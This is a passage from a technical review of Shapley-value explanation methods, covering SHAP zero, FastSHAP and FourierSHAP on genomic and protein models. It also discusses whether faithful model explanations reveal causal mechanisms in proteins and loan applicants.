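These correlations test the model and the surrogate together. A correlation of 0.58 could come from a poor surrogate of an excellent model or an excellent surrogate of a mediocre model. Telling these cases apart would require TIGER's own correlation with the same measurements. Even then, a surrogate could match the model's accuracy while making different errors.

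Tsui and colleagues conclude that the surrogate captured interactions the regressions missed. That is plausible, but the regressions also learned from far less data. They used only the models' training sequences, while SHAP zero queried each model millions of times. The pairwise regression for inDelphi had to estimate about 12,500 effects, and it was fitted to inDelphi's predictions because experimental frequencies weren't available for training. A fairer test would fit a pairwise surrogate to the same millions of queries. If that surrogate did worse than SHAP zero, the difference would be good evidence of higher-order interactions in the model.

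### Interactions and known biology

SHAP zero's interaction values have weaker support than its SHAP values. Tsui and colleagues compared the interaction values with SHAP-IQ's, but SHAP-IQ was so slow that they ran it on only a few sequences and limited the number of sites per interaction.

| | TIGER | inDelphi | Tranception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation for shared interactions | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
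| Sequences SHAP-IQ explained | 8 | 4 | 50 |
| Most sites per SHAP-IQ interaction | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The correlations between SHAP zero and SHAP-IQ cover only interactions that both methods found. For TIGER, the shared interactions were 95% of SHAP zero's but only 5% of SHAP-IQ's. For inDelphi, they were 85% of SHAP-IQ's but 3% of SHAP zero's, so the comparison leaves nearly all of SHAP zero's inDelphi interactions unchecked.

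SHAP-IQ is also an uncertain reference for the first two models. Tsui and colleagues accepted its settings once its values had an R² above 0.6 with those from the largest number of queries they tried. Even perfect interaction values might therefore not correlate with it much more strongly. For Tranception, SHAP-IQ converged fully, but the correlation was the lowest of the three. This may be due to the different backgrounds, since interactions also depend on which amino acids the average includes.

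The most convincing interactions SHAP zero finds are in inDelphi, because a known repair mechanism predicts their sign. A cell can repair a cut by lining up two identical short stretches of DNA on either side of it, then deleting one copy and everything between them. If GC occurs at positions 17–18 and again at 21–22, this repair removes four letters and shifts the reading frame. SHAP zero gives this combination an interaction of +1.98 for frameshift frequency. If TC occurs at 18–19 and 21–22, the repair removes three letters and preserves the frame, and the interaction is −5.64.

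Both patterns involve four positions, so SHAP-IQ couldn't have found them with its limit of three. Their agreement with biology makes them plausible, but it doesn't prove that inDelphi uses them to the extent SHAP zero estimates. An investigator could test this by changing one copy of a repeat in many sequences and comparing inDelphi's predictions before and after.

The TIGER evidence is less specific. Biologists expect the seed region, where the guide RNA first pairs with its target, to matter most. This region covers 7 of the 26 positions and contained 52% of SHAP zero's interactions, compared with 34% of SHAP-IQ's. Tsui and colleagues count this in SHAP zero's favour. But if TIGER had learned to rely on other positions, the more faithful method would have looked worse.

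The proline result described earlier needs similar caution. At site 5 of green fluorescent protein, proline had an average SHAP value of −0.041. Its interaction with asparagine at site 7 was +0.009, which would offset about a fifth of that. Lysine at site 5 and proline at site 9 had an interaction of +0.011. But proline also had negative interactions, such as −0.010 with valine and −0.007 with phenylalanine. These effects are small, and they come from the model for which SHAP zero and SHAP-IQ agreed least. Four queries to Tranception (neither substitution, each one alone, and both) would measure an interaction directly in a given protein. Repeating the queries in other variants would show whether the interaction persists.

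### FastSHAP's failure on the sequence models

Tsui and colleagues ran FastSHAP on the same three models. It was faster than SHAP zero on all of them, but the correlations between its values and KernelSHAP's were −0.39 for TIGER, 0.08 for inDelphi and 0.03 for Tranception. A user could not detect this failure from FastSHAP's output alone, only by comparing it with a slower method.

Tsui and colleagues blame the fact that a sequence model's output can depend heavily on a few particular sites. In their set-up, FastSHAP first trained a network to imitate the model on partly masked sequences, then trained a second network to produce SHAP values from the first. They argue that the first network would need to be trained on nearly every combination of masked sites.

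The set-up may also be at fault. The imitating network had only three layers of 128 units, and most of the other settings were defaults for an image dataset. Tsui and colleagues also had to replace the training objective, because the software was designed for classification. An explainer that had learned nothing would normally have a correlation near zero, so −0.39 suggests a systematic error. Gorji and colleagues skipped the imitating network and averaged the real model's outputs over background rows. Their version of FastSHAP was more accurate than FourierSHAP in one of four comparisons, three of which used protein models. So the failure is not evidence against all explainers that learn to output SHAP values.

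### Independent tests in 2026

Fumagalli and colleagues also included FourierSHAP in the benchmark they used to test OddSHAP. FourierSHAP had the largest error on seven of the eight tasks, and its mean squared error was between about 90 and 2,400 times LeverageSHAP's. None of the tasks came from the original experiments.

This result shows that sparse recovery can be very inaccurate with few queries. It isn't a failed replication, because the benchmark started afresh for each input. Estimators that fitted boosted trees to the same number of masks did much better, so the recovery algorithm may be the weak point even when the function is fairly sparse.

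*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) examines the later step of discarding small Fourier terms. ProxySPEX expands its fitted trees into these terms and normally keeps the fewest that hold 95% of the total squared weight. On COIL2000, a dataset of insurance customers, raising the threshold to 99.9% still discarded more than 48% of the terms and didn't substantially improve the results. The paper's own method, ProxySHAP, avoids this step by computing interaction values directly from the fitted trees.

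In the forests that Gorji and colleagues tested, keeping 99.95% of the squared weight was enough for nearly exact SHAP values. The COIL2000 result suggests that interaction estimates can be more sensitive to the dropped terms, because many individually negligible terms can add up. A high R² for a surrogate's outputs therefore doesn't guarantee accurate interaction values, and an analyst who plans to report interactions should test them directly.

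## Does a faithful explanation of the model tell us about the protein or the person?

A biologist who has accurate SHAP values for Tranception usually wants to learn about green fluorescent protein, not Tranception. The biologist usually reasons that because the model predicts the measurements well and the explanation is faithful to the model, the explanation describes how the protein works. People reason the same way about borrowers and patients. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which calls for firmer foundations in explainability research, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. Twenty of them wanted to understand patterns in their data, and only three mentioned complying with regulations.

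### Where the inference breaks

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that we can't infer how a protein or borrower produces an outcome from an explanation of a model, however accurate the model and however faithful the explanation. Accuracy tests compare the model's outputs with real outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model, but neither examines the process that produces the outcome.

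In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, and the networks did well on held-out images. Attribution maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letter that marks the patient's left or right side. To test the maps, the researchers swapped the letters between positive and negative images. This changed the networks' output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the maps had correctly shown that the networks relied on the letters. But the letters predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

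Testing at more hospitals wouldn't expose a misleading feature that accompanies the disease everywhere. If sick patients always lie differently on the table, a network that detects posture and one that detects disease make the same predictions on every available image. An image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture would distinguish them, but someone has to produce it, for example by editing an existing image or finding a ward that positions everyone identically. Either way, this requires knowledge of the disease that neither the model nor its explanation contains.

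Oh and Jin extend the argument to a model that is right on every possible input, since it could still compute its answers by a different mechanism from nature's. This applies only partly to protein attributions, because SHAP values and Fourier coefficients depend only on a model's outputs. If a model matched the measured brightness of all 8,192 Entacmaea variants, its interaction terms would equal the protein's. Experimenters made those mutations deliberately, so the terms would also correctly describe what each mutation does. They still wouldn't show whether two amino acids touch, or whether a mutation dims the protein because it disrupts folding or because it disrupts the light-emitting part.

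Nobody assigns incomes to loan applicants at random, so even a model that predicts correctly for every applicant on file may be wrong about the effect of a pay rise. Oh and Jin conclude that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the world, but that we need outside evidence, such as established theory or an experiment, to confirm it.

### Two accurate models, two explanations

Suppose that income and savings both affect whether people repay loans. We measure each in standard deviations from the average, and an applicant's true risk of default, in percent, is

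20 − 3 × income − 3 × savings

Income and savings have a correlation of 0.8. One lender's model predicts risk as 20 − 5.4 × income, and another predicts it as 20 − 5.4 × savings. The coefficient is 5.4 because it combines the included feature's own contribution (3) with part of the omitted feature's (0.8 × 3). Each model explains 90% of the variance in true risk, so they are equally accurate.

An applicant is one standard deviation below average on both features. The last row of the table applies SHAP to the true formula.

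| | Risk | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of savings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income model | 25.4% | +5.4 | 0 |
| Savings model | 25.4% | 0 | +5.4 |
| True formula | 26% | +3 | +3 |

The two models make the same prediction for this applicant, but their explanations are opposite. Each explanation describes its model exactly but is wrong about the applicant. A model with both features would be more accurate here. But if the correlation between the features were 0.99, either one-feature model would explain 99.5% of the variance, and few datasets could show that both features matter.

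In boosted trees, how credit is divided between income and savings can depend on which one the first tree happens to split on. If it splits on income, later trees fit the remaining errors, which leaves less for savings to explain, so income gets most of the credit. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) reports that training one very large ensemble makes the problem worse.

*The Attribution Impossibility* uses such pairs of models to prove its theorem. If two equally good models rely mainly on different features, a faithful ranking must change from one model to the other. A ranking that stays the same must either misdescribe one of the models or leave the two features tied. The paper found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. It recommends averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which reduces reversals to below 1% but leaves interchangeable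 features tied.

Averaging makes the explanation stable, but not necessarily true. In the loan example, the average gives each feature 2.7, close to the correct 3. But suppose only income affected repayment, and savings tracked income almost perfectly. Half the retrained models might then use savings, and the average would attribute half of income's effect to savings, which has none. The average also doesn't describe any single model, so it can't explain a refusal by one particular model.

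*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often accurate models differ in their explanations. The study trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP feature rankings on cases where all five predicted the same class. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression.

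On a US census dataset, explanations of boosted trees attributed income predictions mainly to marital status, family relationship and occupation, while explanations of logistic regression attributed them to education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might therefore investigate the logistic regression and pass the boosted trees, even though both models made the same predictions for the people compared.

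However, the models were not fully equivalent. They agreed on the class but not necessarily on the probability, and logistic regression was less accurate on average (79.2%, against 81.8–82.7% for the trees). Thackshanaramana also used different SHAP estimators for the trees and the logistic regression, which may have added to the disagreement. Retraining boosted trees with a new random seed left the rankings unchanged, which Thackshanaramana takes as evidence that the type of model causes the disagreement. But the software's default settings involve no random sampling, so retraining with a new seed would normally produce the same model.

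### Testing a claim about a protein

Biologists can settle a question by making the right protein and testing it, but few studies of explanations do so. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) used a language model to extract data from 3,575 studies for *Position*, their paper on how genomics researchers evaluate explanations. Only 2.81% tested their interpretations in the laboratory, and nearly half relied on visual inspection. For protein language models, Hunklinger and Ferruz describe studies that compared attributions with established rules, such as which amino acids attract water. Such agreement is reassuring, but it only weakly supports claims that nobody has tested.

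Laboratory tests of a model's predictions are more common, but they don't test its explanation. In *Charting γ-secretase substrates by explainable AI*, Breimann, Kamp and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict which proteins an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease can cut, and used SHAP to show which parts of each protein drove the prediction. Their experiments had an 88% success rate for predictions about which proteins the enzyme cuts. To test the attributions, they would also need to mutate the amino acids with the largest SHAP values and check whether this affects cutting more than similar mutations elsewhere do.

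Good predictions may not extend to new variants. *Heterogeneity of the GFP fitness landscape and data-driven protein design* reports an experiment on fluorescent proteins with 48 predicted mutations. Predictions were 50–60% accurate for variants of one natural protein but 8% accurate for variants of another.

Zhou and colleagues did compare attributions with experimental evidence. They studied transcription factors, proteins that attach to short stretches of DNA called motifs. They trained three DNA models to predict whether each of five factors binds a given sequence, then applied five attribution methods. For each sequence, they found the stretch with the highest total attribution and measured its overlap with the experimentally supported binding site. These are the results for one of the models:

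| Transcription factor | Why they chose it | Typical overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CTCF | long, clear motif | above 0.5 |
| MAX | long, clear motif | 0.2–0.4 |
| GATA1 | short, variable motif | 0.2–0.4, near zero for one method |
| SP1 | binds DNA rich in G and C | near zero |
| TBP | binds DNA rich in A and T | near zero |

An overlap near zero could mean that the attribution misdescribes the model, or that the model relies on the general composition of the DNA instead of the motif, in which case a faithful attribution would miss the binding site too. Zhou and colleagues also masked the highest-ranked positions, which barely changed the model's predictions for SP1 and TBP. This result fits a poor attribution, but it also fits a model that relies on composition, because many positions would each contribute a little.

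On a smaller scale, *IECata* compares attention weights from its model of enzyme efficiency with mutations that researchers had already tested. These weights are internal to the model and are not SHAP values. In three of four enzymes, a key mutation site had the highest or second-highest weight. Such enzymes usually have several hundred amino acids, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison tests which sites matter, but not how they interact.

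*Double Mutant Cycles as a Tool to Address Folding, Binding, and Allostery* explains the double-mutant cycle, the standard test of whether two mutations interact. The test compares the natural protein, the two single mutants, and the double mutant. Suppose one mutation weakens binding by 1.0 kilocalorie per mole and the other by 1.5. If they act independently, the double mutant's binding should be weaker by 2.5 kilocalories per mole. If it is weaker by only 1.2, the interaction energy is 1.3. The calculation uses energies because independent effects add up on that scale, but not when measured as changes in the fraction of protein bound.

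This design can test an interaction that SHAP zero or a similar method finds in a model. If the measurements don't show the interaction, the investigator can query the model on the same four sequences. If the model's outputs don't show it either, the explanation was wrong. If they do, the explanation correctly described an error in the model.

Published data on opsins, the light-sensitive proteins of the eye, allow a test of this kind. *Discovering genotype–phenotype relationships with machine learning and the Visual Physiology Opsin Database* describes a model that predicts the wavelength an opsin absorbs best. The researchers left three double mutants whose mutations are known to interact out of the training data. For one of them, adding the effects of the two single mutations gives 477.5 nanometres, but the measured value is 485. The model predicted 485.2, and it came within 1.5 nanometres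 of the measured values for the other two. A model trained only on natural proteins predicted none of the three interactions. The test covers only three mutants, and it checks the model's interactions directly rather than through an attribution.

A convincing test also needs control pairs that the model predicts will not interact. The model in *Evolutionary Constraints Improve Protein Large Language Model Predictions for Protein Stability*, for example, predicted that almost any two mutations in the tumour suppressor TP53 would have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers therefore compared pairs known to interact with control pairs the same distance apart. In 10 of 12 cases, the known pairs were further above the general trend than the controls.

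One double-mutant cycle measures an interaction in only one version of the protein, while SHAP-based interaction values average over many. *Massively parallel genetic perturbation suggests the energetic structure* comes closer to testing an average. It covers 42,954 variants of amyloid-β, the peptide that forms plaques in Alzheimer's disease, and measures each pair of mutations in a median of 1,024 variants. If an explanation implies that two mutations usually reinforce each other, data like these can test whether they do so in most variants.

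### What would a higher income do?

For the applicant in the loan example, the SHAP value of income is +5.4 in one model and 0 in the other. We can't tell from either value what would happen if the applicant earned more, because that depends on what else would change.

Suppose that raising a person's income by one standard deviation eventually raises their savings by half a standard deviation, and that the rest of the correlation between the two comes from causes such as family wealth, which a pay rise doesn't affect. Suppose too that the formula for true risk is causal. The table shows the change in risk, in percentage points, when income rises by one standard deviation.

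| | Income model | Savings model | True risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing only the income on the application | −5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| A real pay rise, after savings adjust | −5.4 | −2.7 | −4.5 |

The first row needs no assumptions about people, because anyone with query access can edit the income and rerun the model. The SHAP value gives the same answer in these linear models, but the impossibility theorem described earlier implies that it may have the wrong sign in models with interactions or nonlinear effects.

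The second row requires further assumptions. To predict the model's new output, we need to know which other features income affects and by how much, and the lender must keep using the same model. To predict the change in true risk, we also need to know how income and savings affect repayment. If steady employment raises income and also makes people more likely to repay, but isn't recorded in the data, the association between income and repayment will overstate how much a pay rise would improve repayment.

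Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that all explanation ultimately requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes. To do the calculation for one person, we first infer the applicant's unrecorded circumstances. Our applicant's income of −1 implies savings of −0.5, but the actual savings are −1, so other causes account for the remaining −0.5. We then set income to 0 and, finally, recalculate everything that depends on it. Savings become −0.5, and the true risk falls from 26% to 21.5%.

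Karimi presents a theorem that the true causal model is sufficient to answer six basic questions about data, models and decisions, and argues that it is also necessary. The result is partly true by definition, because Karimi counts an answer as accurate and complete only if it matches the true causal model. The argument is convincing for loan applicants who ask what they should change in their lives. But an auditor who wants to know how a lender's program responds to an edited form doesn't need a causal model of borrowers, because the auditor can query the program.

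### Explaining the black box or replacing it

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case against relying on explanations of black-box models in 2019. If an explanation always agreed with the black box, it could replace the black box. If it sometimes disagrees, it is wrong about some cases, and the people affected may not know which. For important decisions, Rudin therefore recommends a model that people can read directly, and argues that for tables with meaningful columns such a model is usually as accurate as a black box, or nearly so.

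One objection to using interpretable models instead is that they are sometimes less accurate, though the average loss in the earlier comparison of additive models was small. Another is that many people who need an explanation didn't choose the model. A regulator can't redesign a lender's system, and a biologist who uses a published protein model rarely has the means to train a replacement. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer interpretable models where feasible but accept that post-hoc methods are often the only option for large modern models.

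*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes an 8-billion-parameter language model whose output scores are exact sums of separate contributions, some of which come from concepts that people can name. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. A conventional neural network still determines which concepts apply, so only the last stage of the calculation can be inspected.

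*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) objects that an interpretable model simplifies the world just as an explanation simplifies a black box, so both are acceptable if we know their limits. The comparison is useful, but the two kinds of error have different consequences. An interpretable credit model that oversimplifies borrowers will make some bad decisions, but a refused applicant can still learn the real reason. If an explanation oversimplifies a black box, the applicant may receive a reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

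Choosing an interpretable model also doesn't solve the problem of inferring how the world works. The income model in the loan example is a single line that anyone can read, but it overstates the direct effect of income by 80%. Biologists can reduce this problem by building known physics into the model. For example, Faure and Lehner's software estimates energies and interactions that a double-mutant cycle can measure. The physics still comes from outside the data, and the estimates may be wrong if that physics doesn't suit the protein.

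A sparse surrogate weakens Rudin's objection without removing it. If its R² is 1 on every input that matters, it is the same function as the black box and can't be wrong about any of them. But people can't read a surrogate with 2,000 terms. If 30 terms reproduce the black box almost perfectly, the lender could make the decisions with those terms instead, and every explanation would then be exact.

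Whether replacing the black box with the surrogate would reduce accuracy depends on how well the surrogate predicts defaults, which its R² against the black box doesn't measure. With an R² of 0.97, the 3% of variance in the black box's predictions that the surrogate misses could reflect real patterns among borrowers or noise that the black box fit in training. In the second case, the surrogate would be the better predictor. The lender can find out by comparing both models' predictions with the outcomes of loans that weren't used to train either one. A biologist who must keep the black box can use the surrogate's largest interaction terms as a list of double mutants to build.
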